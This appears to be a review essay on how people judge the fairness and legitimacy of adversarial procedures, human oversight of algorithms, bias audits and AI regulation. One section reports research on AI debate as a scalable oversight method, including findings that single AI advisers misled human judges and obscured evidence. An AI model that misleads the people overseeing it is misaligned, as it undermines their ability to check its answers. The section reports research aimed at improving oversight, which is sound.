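*And Justice for All* (Lind, Huo and Tyler, 1994) describes a reanalysis of the four-country and Hong Kong data. How fair people thought a procedure was predicted their preference far better than whether they thought it favoured their side. The paper also reports a new study that asked 309 Berkeley students from four ethnic groups how they would handle a personal dispute over money or an insult. All four groups preferred persuasion and negotiation to the other options, which included arbitration. Adversarial hearings may therefore appeal to people only when someone else is going to decide anyway.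 The borrower is in that position, although he might rather negotiate a smaller loan.

### Truth and justice

The students in the 1980 experiment thought an adversarial trial gave a more accurate verdict. But in the first of two studies in *The Truth-Justice Tradeoff* (Sevier, 2014), people thought the adversarial system produced less truth than the inquisitorial system, though more justice. The defendants in the 1980 experiment had gone through a trial and knew they were innocent, which may explain the different views of accuracy.

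In the second study, the outcome of the dispute strongly affected how much truth and justice people saw in the adversarial system, but not how much they saw in the inquisitorial one. This is discouraging for an organisation that adopts adversarial review to win over the people it turns down. The finding doesn't contradict LaTour's result, though, since losers can think much less of an adversarial hearing than winners do and still prefer it to a single investigator.

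Sevier (2020) also measured legitimacy. In one experiment, 198 Americans read about a woman who sued a drug company after its antibiotic made her ill. Either the two parties called their own witnesses and cross-examined each other's, or the judge called and questioned them all. Participants gave ratings out of 7:

| What participants rated | Adversarial | Inquisitorial |
|---|---|---|
| How well the procedure finds the truth | 4.62 | 5.13 |
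| How justly it treats people | 5.08 | 3.67 |
| Legitimacy of the court and its decisions | 4.97 | 4.98 |

People do not seem to judge legitimacy by accuracy alone. The inquisitorial court was rated higher on truth but not on legitimacy, probably because its lower rating for justice cancelled out that advantage. In Sevier's statistical model, the routes through perceived justice raised the adversarial court's legitimacy by about 0.7 points in total, and the routes through witness credibility and accuracy lowered it by about the same amount.

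The experiment is some of the better evidence that people accept a procedure for reasons other than accuracy. But Sevier's model has the same weakness as Chen and colleagues' mediation analysis, because he randomised the procedure but not what people believed about it. The participants were observers of somebody else's lawsuit, and the sample was small enough that the true difference in legitimacy could be about 0.4 points in either direction.

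In another experiment, 339 people considered a case in which a driver had hit a child. When the question was whether the defendant had been the driver, 55 per cent preferred the inquisitorial procedure. When he admitted driving and the question was whether he had been careful enough, 67 per cent preferred the adversarial one. Sevier concludes from this experiment that matching the procedure to the dispute adds legitimacy, but it asked people which procedure they preferred, not how legitimate they found the court. On this evidence, the borrower might want an investigator to find out whose missed payment it was, and an advocate to argue that the bank shouldn't count his postcode.

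### AI debate

In 2018 the AI safety researchers Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a similar procedure, called debate, for a different purpose, which was to supervise AI systems more capable than the people overseeing them. Two AI models argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge, either a person or a weaker model, decides which answer is right. The idea is that a judge who couldn't find a mistake alone may recognise it once the opposing model points it out.

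Researchers usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single AI adviser argues for one answer and the judge can often question it. Experimenters typically give the adviser the wrong answer to defend half the time. In an experiment from *Confirmation bias* (2025), stronger advisers made judges less accurate because judges agreed with them more. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), human judges often went wrong because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence.

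Early results for debate depended on what the judge could see. In experiments from 2022, short debates didn't help people answer questions about a text. Debate later beat consultancy when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't, and Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debates between stronger language models also helped weaker judges in that situation. Kenton and colleagues (2024) found weak or no benefits when the judge had the same information as the debaters. Some of the early gains may therefore have come from debaters quoting the hidden text rather than from judges getting better at checking arguments.

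More recent experiments with human judges are more encouraging. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people with mainstream or sceptical views on COVID-19 judged claims about the disease. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used claims about ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as mirror life. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each claim, each taking three turns of up to 100 words.

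| Claims judged | Correct before and after a debate | Correct before and after a single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Little-known science and technology | 41.3% → 57.6% | 51.3% → 48.8% |

Accuracy started low in the second experiment partly because Carro and colleagues arranged for about half the judges to begin with a false belief. Debate raised accuracy substantially, but judges chose between two statements, so random guessing would have been right 50 per cent of the time. Giving several judges a weighted vote worked better, raising accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent.

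Results with AI judges are mixed. In one of the settings that Carro and colleagues tested, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 79.0 per cent, a drop that was not statistically significant. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested a version in which one model proposes a solution to a coding or logic problem and a critic agrees or disagrees with it. Debate helped the judge in three of five pairings of models. It seemed to help only when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked the criticism instead of just summarising it. Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference.

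Cooperation may improve accuracy more than opposition does. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes a cooperative method that narrows a disagreement to simpler points the judge can verify. The method improved judges' accuracy by 12.9 per cent on average.

All these experiments measured whether judges reached the right answer. No participant had a loan, a job or anything else at stake in the verdict, and the researchers never asked the people being decided about whether they would accept a decision made this way. The mock trials come closer, but they involved human lawyers.

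### Whether the courtroom results carry over

In the mock trials, defendants were significantly more satisfied only when there were two lawyers and one was on the defendant's side and chosen by him. AI debate guarantees only that there are two debaters. If the bank used it to check refusals, one model would defend the refusal and the other would argue against it. The second model would argue for the result the borrower wants, but he wouldn't have chosen the model or told it anything, and he might not know that it existed. It also couldn't argue that the missed payment belonged to someone else if nothing in the bank's file suggested this.

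In the version that Elasky and colleagues tested, the critic may agree with the first model. This makes sense if the aim is accuracy, since forcing a model to defend an answer it rates as wrong could mislead the judge. But if both models agreed with the refusal, nobody would argue for the borrower, and the process would again be something like an inquisitorial review.

In LaTour's experiment, the observers, unlike the defendants, responded only to the number of lawyers, so the public might like AI debate more than borrowers who were denied loans do.

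A bank could let the borrower brief one of the models, correct its arguments and choose which points to press. This would cost far less than a lawyer, and both sides could use equally capable models. But the other model would make the strongest available case against lending to him, which might upset him more than a short refusal letter. A cooperative procedure might suit people who dislike confrontation, as the Hong Kong students may have.

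### An experiment on acceptance

Researchers could test all this by inviting people to apply for a well-paid online job and having software reject every application. A review would then uphold or reverse each rejection at random. Afterwards the researchers would explain the deception and pay everyone the same. The experiment would vary three things independently:

- Procedure: an AI reviewer reconsiders the application alone, or hears two AI models argue for and against the rejection first.
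- Stated accuracy: the company says that such reviews reach the right answer in 70 or 90 per cent of cases.
- Result: the review upholds the rejection or reverses it.

Participants would say whether they accepted the decision and whether the company had the right to decide this way. They would also estimate how accurate the review was, because people don't always believe the accuracy figures that researchers give them. If people want only error correction and believe the figures, acceptance should be higher at 90 per cent accuracy than at 70, and the debate should make no difference at either level. The debate could raise acceptance at both levels if people want respect and standing, even among those whose rejection the review upholds.

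The relational account could be right even if the debate made no difference, because two models that never hear from the applicant may not make her feel respected. The experiment therefore needs a third procedure, in which she chooses and briefs the model that argues for her. If acceptance rises only under this procedure, people want from AI advocates what the students in the mock trials wanted from lawyers. The experiment could also include some debates without rebuttals. If people accept rejections more often when their side can reply, even after learning that replies don't make the review more accurate, accuracy is unlikely to be the reason.

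The experiment would have to be large. Legitimacy ratings in Sevier's 2020 drug-company experiment had a standard deviation of about 1.5 points. Suppose a debate raised legitimacy by 0.3 points, about as much as a hearing raised fairness ratings in Chen and colleagues' court stories. Researchers would need about 400 people whose rejection stands for each procedure to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this gain. Three procedures would require 1,200, plus the applicants whose rejections are reversed. Testing whether the gain differs by 0.3 points between the two accuracy levels would take about four times as many people.

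## Human decision-makers and human reviewers

An organisation can put a person at very different points in an automated procedure, and surveys often treat them all as "human involvement". Suppose a woman who has lost her job applies for emergency housing support. Her bank statement shows a deposit of £3,000, which is a loan from her sister. The office's software counts it as income and rates her as ineligible. Whether an official can put this right depends on his role:

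| Arrangement | What the official sees | What he can change |
|---|---|---|
| He decides alone | Her whole application, without a rating | The decision, and he can ask about the deposit first |
| He decides with AI advice | Her whole application and a recommendation to refuse | The decision, if he is willing to depart from the recommendation |
| He decides only the cases that the software passes on | Other people's applications | Nothing in her case, which never reaches him |
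| He supervises the software | Refusal rates, alerts and perhaps a sample of files | Her refusal, if something leads him to open her file |

Software can send human reviewers the strongest applications, as in one of Wang and colleagues' hiring systems, or the ones it cannot easily classify, as in Yurrita and colleagues' loan scenario. Under either rule, an applicant whom the software rates as clearly ineligible would not reach a human reviewer.

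*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes three roles for people overseeing AI. A person "in the loop" approves each decision, a person "on the loop" monitors the system and steps in on exceptions, and a person "over the loop" sets its objectives and reviews its overall performance. Approving each decision gives the most control, but it is slow, and reviewers start rubber-stamping when cases arrive too fast. Monitoring depends on vigilance, which fades over time. Someone who reviews only overall performance notices harm to individuals late and might miss some of it entirely.

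### Degrees of human involvement

Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2023), in *Fair Governance With Humans and Machines*, compared four of these degrees of involvement directly. They showed 1,598 people in the United States three kinds of public decision: where to send police, which pupils a school should admit, and where to settle refugees. In one version, officials worked alone. In another, they received an algorithm's assessment but always did their own analysis too. In a third, they usually relied on the algorithm and only sometimes did their own analysis. In the last, the algorithm decided and nobody could override it. Participants didn't learn how any case turned out. They rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7:

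| Who decides | Policing | School admissions | Refugee placement | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human alone | 4.51 | 5.15 | 5.00 | 4.89 |
| Human with algorithm, always doing own analysis | 5.02 | 5.29 | 5.29 | 5.20 |
| Human with algorithm, usually relying on it | 4.74 | 4.86 | 4.94 | 4.84 |
| Algorithm alone | 4.50 | 4.70 | 4.71 | 4.64 |

On average, participants thought it was fairest when a person and an algorithm both assessed the case. They rated officials who usually relied on the algorithm about as highly as officials who worked without one. Even the algorithm alone scored above the midpoint of the scale.

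Participants also rated how accurate each procedure was, which helps test the error-correction account. They thought the double assessment was the most accurate, and this belief explained a considerable part of why they rated it fairer than the human alone. But it didn't explain why they thought the algorithm alone was the least fair, since they rated it about as accurate as the human alone (4.83 and 4.90 out of 7). People may therefore want a human added to an algorithm because two assessments catch more mistakes, but object to having no human at all for some other reason.

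Chen and colleagues, by contrast, attributed just under 30 per cent of the human-AI fairness gap to beliefs about accuracy. Neither team randomised those beliefs, so both estimates are uncertain. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach also asked participants whether they would want the procedure if the decision affected them personally, and whether they would want it for the public. The answers didn't seem to differ, but imagining that a decision affects you is very different from receiving a refusal.

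### The kind of task

*Understanding perception of algorithmic decisions* (Lee, 2018) found that the preference for a human decision-maker depended on the task. Each of 228 Americans read about one decision at work, made by either a manager or an algorithm. Two of the four decisions, assigning maintenance jobs in a factory and scheduling shifts in a coffee shop, required what Lee calls mechanical skills. The other two, choosing job applicants to interview and evaluating call-centre staff from recordings, required human skills such as judging tone or character.

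Participants rated the manager and the algorithm about equally fair for the mechanical tasks, but they rated the manager fairer for hiring (5.78 out of 7, against 4.20 for the algorithm) and for evaluating staff (6.11 against 3.39). Lee had predicted the opposite, reasoning that people would expect an algorithm to be less biased where there was more room for human preferences.

Participants' comments suggest that they mostly doubted the algorithm's competence, which fits the error-correction account. One wrote of the job applicant, "He could have a great resume but not hit the key phrases." But many participants defended the manager's decisions by saying that choosing and evaluating people was her job. This is closer to a belief about who has the right to decide.

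The shift-scheduling story shows how little the decision-maker can matter. Both versions scored below 4, mainly because participants thought it unfair to call someone in at a few hours' notice, and they found this no more acceptable when a human manager did it.

Lee collected the answers in September 2016, from only about 30 people per version. Many participants said a computer couldn't assess a tone of voice or a conversation. People who have since talked to chatbots may be less sure of that, so the gap for such tasks could well be smaller now. Lee also compared a human alone with an algorithm alone, so the results don't show whether supervision would have closed the gap.

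### Politicians and AI

In *Artificial Intelligence for EU Decision-Making*, Starke and Lünich asked about legitimacy more directly. In April 2019 they showed 572 members of a German-language survey panel the same chart of the European Union's annual budget. One group read that EU politicians decide the budget. The other groups read about a possible future in which either an AI system decides it or politicians pass a budget that an AI system suggests.

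When politicians passed the AI's suggestion, respondents considered the process as fair and appropriate as when politicians decided alone, and they accepted the budget as readily. When the AI decided alone, they considered the process less fair and were less willing to accept the budget, with both ratings about a third of a point lower on a five-point scale. The budget was always the same, so its contents can't explain the difference. But respondents also thought the AI alone was somewhat less likely than politicians alone to achieve the budget's goals, so doubts about its competence may partly explain the lower ratings.

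Human involvement only partly restored input legitimacy, which is whether citizens can take part in the process and influence it. Respondents rated politicians with an AI about a quarter of a point lower than politicians alone, and the AI alone half a point lower. Even politicians alone averaged only 1.90 out of 5. Respondents had to guess what the politicians did with the AI's suggestion, so some may have pictured a line-by-line debate and others a quick vote.

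### Learning about the risks

Acceptance depends a lot on how much people know about the human's role. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, analysed responses from 1,198 people in the United Kingdom who read about tax returns, welfare benefits and bail. In some descriptions, officials or judges did the work. Others had AI doing much of it and listed the benefits, such as faster refunds. The rest listed the same benefits and added one of three risks: government could no longer manage without the AI, people could hardly challenge its decisions, or nobody could see how it reached them.

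Participants rated their trust in government and their sense of losing control, both from 1 to 7:

| Description | Trust in government | Felt loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| People do the work | 3.21 | 4.14 |
| AI, with benefits | 3.71 | 4.50 |
| AI, with benefits and dependence on AI | 2.70 | 5.43 |
| AI, with benefits and decisions hard to challenge | 2.76 | 5.36 |
| AI, with benefits and unclear reasoning | 2.66 | 5.43 |

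The benefits raised trust by half a point, but participants also felt less in control. Any one of the risks erased that gain and lowered trust well below the level for human officials.

The wording partly explains the size of the initial gain. The description of human officials emphasized tedium, mistakes and delays, while the AI description that listed benefits mentioned no drawbacks. A fairer description of the officials might have produced a smaller gain or none. The questions were also about government in general, and someone can distrust the government and still accept a tax bill.

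In the tax story about decisions that are hard to challenge, a human auditor officially has to sign every assessment, but after staff cuts the remaining auditors have no time to check them and become "a mere rubber stamp". Trust was 0.57 points lower than for human officials. In the welfare story, which has similar reviewers, it was only 0.20 points lower, a difference that could be due to chance. Neither figure isolates the effect of rubber-stamping, because in both stories AI also handles the first round of objections, and getting a human to reconsider is slow and difficult.

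### Why the studies disagree

Experiments tend to find a larger benefit from human involvement when a person makes the decision than when a person supervises. Wang and colleagues found a large effect when a person made the final choice, while Yurrita and colleagues found no significant effect when an employee only checked doubtful cases. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach found that the benefit depended on how often officials did their own analysis. Compared with the algorithm alone, officials who always did so raised fairness ratings by 0.56 points, while those who only sometimes did so raised them by 0.20. The smaller gain is roughly an eighth of a standard deviation in their data, too small for Yurrita and colleagues to detect reliably with 267 participants.

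How people compare humans with algorithms also depends on who the human is. For policing, Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's participants rated a police officer no higher than an algorithm when each worked alone. The researchers suggest that repeated abuses by police had reduced trust in officers. In the school case, the human decision-maker was an admissions board, and participants may have trusted a group more than an individual. An experiment that compares software with a distrusted official may find no preference for humans, even among people who care strongly about human judgement.

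Across domains, people seem more comfortable with AI that assists people than with AI that replaces them. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviews 251 studies of public attitudes and describes more support where people see AI as adding to human capacity, as in medical diagnosis, and more scepticism where they see it as replacing human judgement. *Legal Affiliates' Views on Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Kleanthous and Kasinidou, 2025) cites research on courts in which people found AI more acceptable for gathering information than for choosing or carrying out a decision. Putting a human in the loop may therefore increase acceptance less than limiting what the AI does.

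How a reviewer's work is described may matter as much as the work itself. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach told participants in neutral terms that officials usually relied on the algorithm, and participants rated this about as fair as a purely human decision. When Wuttke and colleagues attributed similar reliance to staff cuts and overload, trust fell. The studies differ in too many other ways to compare cleanly, but people may accept light supervision partly because they don't know how light it is.

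### Reviewers who defer or interfere

Human oversight can make decisions more acceptable without making them better. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 policies from around the world. Of these, 20 restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 emphasise the discretion of the human decision-maker, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". Green argues that all 41 policies assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, and that most of the evidence suggests otherwise.

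Some reviewers defer too much to automated systems, which psychologists call automation bias. It includes following bad advice and failing to act because the system raised no alarm. Green cites an evaluation of live facial recognition in London, where police judged the system's matches correct three times as often as they were. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites research in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI's wrong answer.

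Other reviewers make matters worse by overruling the software. In several American jurisdictions, judges often rejected a risk tool's recommendation to release a defendant and detained more people as a result. Judges also often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Green acknowledges that some evidence is more favorable. Staff who used a child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of its errors.

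Reviewers may also defer selectively. In Dutch experiments on assessing teachers, participants showed no general tendency to follow an algorithm against other evidence. But they were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a human expert. *'Just like I thought'* reports that Dutch police officers trusted and followed AI recommendations that matched their intuition. Explaining the recommendations did not affect their trust. Officers like these might catch a mistake that seems odd to them, but the software would rarely correct their existing prejudices.

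Knowing about a system's bias may help. The selective pattern in the teacher experiments did not appear among 1,345 civil servants who took part shortly after a scandal in which Dutch authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm to check childcare benefits. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) tested the effect of deliberately showing people an AI's bias. Non-experts made parole decisions on their own, with an AI's recommendation, and with both a recommendation and a chart showing how biased the AI was overall, in an order that varied between participants. The charts led to fairer decisions, but it is unclear whether they would still work for a parole officer who had already used them in many cases.

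An online experiment by Sele and Chugunova (2024) provides the clearest evidence that acceptance and accuracy can move in opposite directions. Participants chose between an algorithm's prediction and another person's. They chose the algorithm more often if they could adjust its prediction, but they were less likely to intervene when the prediction was at its worst, and the final decisions became less accurate. However, these participants were using the algorithm and were not subject to its decisions. An applicant for housing support might still welcome the chance of human intervention, but someone else would do the intervening.

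Green's larger worry is that if a human reviewer reassures the public, an agency can adopt a faulty algorithm that it would otherwise have had to fix or abandon, and blame the reviewer when something goes wrong. He proposes that agencies justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision, include evidence that the planned oversight works, and obtain public approval before using the algorithm.

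### Answerability and individual circumstances

Defenders of human decision-makers can accept much of this evidence and still want a person to decide, partly because rules can't anticipate every case. Green himself sets out the argument that social workers, judges and other front-line officials need discretion because their cases vary so much. An official who asks the housing applicant about her £3,000 will learn that she has to pay it back. Software can take this into account only if someone designed it to ask, or to treat loans differently from income.

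This is partly an argument about accuracy, because the official's question prevents a mistake. But discretion also makes decisions less consistent, since another official might not ask. An applicant who explains herself badly, or meets a tired official, may do worse than she would under a fixed rule.

A human official can also answer for a decision. The official can explain a refusal, listen to an objection, admit a mistake and face discipline for carelessness. Applicants could reasonably value this even if the official made no fewer mistakes than the software, because the official owes them reasons and they can insist on getting them. That would fit the relational account, and it might explain why Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's participants disliked having the algorithm decide alone despite thinking it about as accurate as a human. This is only a plausible reading, because none of these experiments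 varied whether the human had to answer for the decision.

The argument is much stronger for an official who reads the file than for one who monitors refusal rates. Someone who approves hundreds of recommendations a day can say little about a refusal they sign. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) criticises oversight research for concentrating on whether the operator exercises good judgement. It argues that the central question is whether the person subject to the decision can still understand, question and reshape it.

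People with legal training may hold the company, rather than the human reviewer, responsible for an unfair system. When Kleanthous and Kasinidou asked 150 law students and young legal professionals who should be accountable if software for ranking job applicants proved unfair, the most common answer was the company that used or owned the system. A named reviewer may help an applicant who wants to talk to someone, but is a poor substitute for an organisation that accepts responsibility.

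### What the AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act deals mainly with supervision. Companies that develop high-risk AI systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The aim is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and the measures must suit the system's risks, its degree of autonomy and the setting. As far as is appropriate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

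- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation or stop it safely.

The rules are stricter for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watch list. At least two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for law enforcement, migration and border control. Article 26 also requires organisations using high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

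These provisions answer some of Green's criticisms, since they mention automation bias and require more than a signature. But an official who knows about the bias may still not have time to read the file. Article 14 also gives the housing applicant no right to have anyone look at her case. An office could comply by having a capable supervisor who can overrule the software, even if that supervisor never opens her application.

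The Digital Omnibus postponed both articles. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026) gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, which include decisions on essential public benefits. The new date for high-risk AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, such as medical devices, is 2 August 2028.

Until then, the applicant's main protection in the EU is Article 22 of the GDPR. It covers only decisions that are "solely" automated, and Green warns that this gives organisations a reason to add a reviewer who merely approves what the software recommends. The CJEU's 2023 ruling on credit scores makes it harder to avoid Article 22 this way.

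## Impartiality and independent audits

An official who handles a housing application may favour people from his own neighbourhood or dislike the applicant's accent. One of the main arguments for using software instead is that it has no personal ties to anyone. It can still reproduce prejudice from the past decisions it was trained on, so independent auditors check for this.

### Impartial but inattentive

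People tend to think software is more impartial than humans, yet most want a human to decide. *Artificial Intelligence Can't Be Charmed* (Claudy, Aquino and Graso, 2022) asked 118 people to imagine applying to two companies, one where a human resources manager chose whom to hire and one where an AI did. On a scale from −10 (the manager is more impartial) to 10 (the AI is), the average answer was 4.18. But about 77 per cent preferred the manager, and participants also thought the manager gave them a better chance of getting the job. One complained that a machine "doesn't take into account my charm". Some people apparently want a decision-maker they can win over, as Lyons and colleagues also found in their study of appeals.

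In a second experiment, 369 people chose whether decisions about jobs, layoffs, university places and loans should be made by software that ignored demographic traits or by a human who preferred people of a certain race, gender, age or social class. When the human's bias favoured the participants, 63 per cent chose the human, but only 19 per cent did when it counted against them. The researchers asked which procedure people would prefer if they wanted to get the job or the loan, so these answers are weak evidence of what people consider fair. In a third group, who didn't know whether the bias would help or hurt them, 63 per cent chose the software. They may have valued neutrality, or may have cared more about avoiding harm from the bias than about benefiting from it.

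Claudy and colleagues conclude that the preference for humans reverses when people have human bias in mind, but their last experiment shows only that it weakens. In that experiment, 318 people imagined being a shop manager whom others in the industry either respected or looked down on. The share who wanted an AI to interview them was 19 per cent among the respected managers and 41 per cent among those looked down on, so most of the second group still chose a human. In the second experiment, the researchers told people outright that the human was biased and the software wasn't, but real applicants rarely know either of these things.

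Neutrality requires attention to the relevant facts as well as impartiality. Newman, Fast and Harmon (2020), in *When eliminating bias isn't fair*, argue that people see algorithms as reductive because they expect algorithms to overlook qualities that are hard to quantify. In one of their experiments, 199 people read about a company that was promoting or laying off half its staff. They rated the fairness of the process at 4.92 out of 7 when managers chose the staff and 4.21 when an algorithm did. Participants thought the algorithm considered more factors in total but gave less attention to leadership, attitude and potential.

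Newman and colleagues then asked 1,654 employees of a large university about a new process for deciding raises, promotions and layoffs. The employees rated an algorithm slightly less fair than a human team (3.35 versus 3.52). They also rated a process that emphasised numbers, such as hours worked, less fair than one that emphasised qualities such as leadership (3.30 versus 3.58). So the criteria mattered at least as much as whether an algorithm or a human team applied them. But telling employees that the algorithm would consider leadership didn't make it seem as fair as the human team. In another experiment, 213 students expected to record a job interview. Telling them what the evaluator would look for made a human evaluator seem fairer, but not an algorithm.

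The paper's title goes further than the experiments by suggesting that people reject a less biased procedure. None of the scenarios told participants that the algorithm was less biased than the managers. The researchers took that possibility from other work. Their results show that people expect software to miss things about them, but not whether people would choose a prejudiced manager over fair software. People's objection to the software is also partly about accuracy, since an evaluation that ignores someone's leadership is incomplete. Newman and colleagues add that ignoring relevant facts about a person probably feels disrespectful too, so their findings fit both the error-correction and the relational account.

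### How a bias audit works

Suppose the company that rejected the job applicant had 200 male and 150 female applicants, and its software passed 100 of the men and 63 of the women on to a recruiter. An auditor would first calculate each group's selection rate, the share of its applicants who were passed on. The auditor would then divide each group's rate by the highest group's rate to get its impact ratio.

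| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 200 | 150 |
| Got through | 100 | 63 |
| Selection rate | 50% | 42% |
| Impact ratio | 1.00 | 0.84 |

American enforcement agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a procedure disadvantages a group. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, note that this "four-fifths rule" is a rule of thumb and not the legal test for discrimination. The company in the example would meet the four-fifths rule if at least 60 women were selected. If the software scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median.

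The rejected applicant can learn very little about her own case from these figures. If women had got through at the same rate as men, 75 of them would have reached the recruiter instead of 63. She can't tell whether she would have been among the other 12, or whether the software misread a date in her file. The ratio also doesn't measure who could do the job. Software that picked people at random would usually have a ratio close to 1, however many good candidates it rejected. And if the software penalises career gaps, the figures will show it only to the extent that women have more gaps than men.

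Missing information can make even the group figures unreliable. Gerchick and colleagues calculate how far a ratio could move if everyone whose group is unknown belonged to the same one. Suppose another 50 applicants didn't state their sex. If all 50 were women and the software rejected them all, the women's selection rate would be 63 out of 200, and the ratio would fall to 0.63. If the software passed them all instead, the ratio would be 1.13. The true ratio is probably between these extremes, but the published 0.84 doesn't reflect this uncertainty.

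*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) proposes a method that checks individual decisions for bias and sends suspicious ones to a human reviewer. This could help the applicant directly if the reviewer had time to look properly. The auditor would need sensitive information about her, such as her race, which the method keeps away from the software that scores her. The method would still detect only bias, so other errors, such as a misread date, could go unnoticed.

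### A benefit for the group and a right for the person

The job seekers in Wang and colleagues' study gave a bias audit less than half the weight they gave an appeal. The example suggests why. Closing the gap between men and women would help 12 of the 87 rejected women and none of the 100 rejected men, and nobody could say which 12. It would probably come too late for those women, because auditors usually study past decisions. Every rejected applicant could appeal and argue their own case. Applicants who care only about their own chances, or about mistakes in their own files, therefore have good reason to prefer an appeal. So do applicants who want respect, because an appeal requires a person to answer them, whereas an audit includes them only in its statistics.

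Audits may also appeal less to applicants who already assume that software is impartial, because an auditor who agrees gives them little extra reassurance. Publishing the figures might even lower acceptance, since applicants who had never thought about bias would learn that women got through less often than men. These explanations are speculative, because Wang and colleagues didn't ask people why they valued the audit less.

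Audits cover people who would never appeal, including those who don't know that software rejected them. Applicants may overlook this advantage when they think about their own case.

### Labels and public demand

Auditors usually write for regulators and other experts, so most people are more likely to see a label than a report. Scharowski and colleagues (2023), in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302 about labels certifying that an AI system has passed an audit. The labels increased trust in AI and willingness to use it, especially when the stakes were high. Interviewees thought labels could ease worries about privacy and data protection, but were less useful against doubts about how well a system worked.

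The survey is some of the most direct evidence that an audit can make people view a system more favorably. However, willingness to use a system matters mainly for customers, who can go elsewhere. A job applicant usually can't choose which software assesses her, and the survey doesn't show whether a label would make her more willing to accept a rejection.

*Regulating AI-Based Remote Biometric Identification* (Kieslich and Lünich, 2024) surveyed Germans about whether they wanted bans, audits and public registers for systems that identify people in public places, for instance by their faces. Demand for regulation didn't depend on whether the authorities used the system live or afterwards, or on whether they were pursuing criminals or protecting an event. People who expected the systems to discriminate wanted stricter regulation, while those who trusted AI or the police were less likely to want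 a ban. Demand for an audit may therefore partly reflect distrust, and an audit won't necessarily satisfy people who would rather ban the system.

Who carries out the assessment may also matter. In *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI*, Kieslich, Morosoli and colleagues (2026) criticise the European Union for leaving risk assessment mainly to the companies that sell AI. They argue that these companies can avoid difficult questions about values, and that outsiders have little reason to regard the results as legitimate. This argument is not a finding from their survey of 488 Germans, which concerned the risks and benefits of using AI for legal advice and mediation.

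### New York City's Local Law 144

In July 2023 New York City became the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. Under Local Law 144, employers who use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor check them every year, publish a summary of the results, and tell applicants that they use such a tool. The audit covers race and sex but not age or disability. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and still comply, although it might be breaking other laws against discrimination.

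In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) describe how 155 students acting as job seekers checked 391 employers and found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The researchers couldn't tell whether the other employers had broken the law or had no duty to publish an audit, a situation they call "null compliance". The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion or lets it overrule other conclusions, so two companies could use identical software and only one would need an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether its tool qualifies.

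Employers also have a financial reason not to publish their audits. A published audit could help someone sue for discrimination, and such a lawsuit can cost far more than the fines for not publishing, which Wright and colleagues put at a theoretical maximum of $547,500 a year.

New York City's Local Law 144 gives applicants few protections they can use themselves. DLA Piper's summary, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), describes a right to opt out of the tool by requesting another selection process. According to Wright and colleagues, however, employers don't have to provide one unless another law requires it, for example for an applicant with a disability. Applicants can often avoid the software only by not applying, and they can't sue under the law.

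The published audits have serious weaknesses. Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching for audits and had found 116 by early November 2024. These covered only about 2 per cent of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. Just over half of the 116 included at least one impact ratio below 0.8, and 83 per cent lacked the race or sex of some applicants. If the applicants with missing details all belonged to one group, 70 per cent of the ratios could be below 0.8. If they instead resembled the applicants whose details were known, the figure was 28 per cent.

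An employer can also rely on an audit with little or no data about its own applicants, because the law lets auditors pool data from several employers that use the same tool. When there is too little real data, auditors may use test data. Some generated the test scores at random, which can't show how the tool treats anyone. Despite such problems, one vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases". An applicant who believed this would be accepting the software on very weak evidence.

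Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that the law also doesn't specify whether to audit the software alone or the whole hiring process around it, how the auditor gets access to the software, or what evidence to collect. An audit of the software alone would miss a recruiter who receives a balanced list and then interviews only men.

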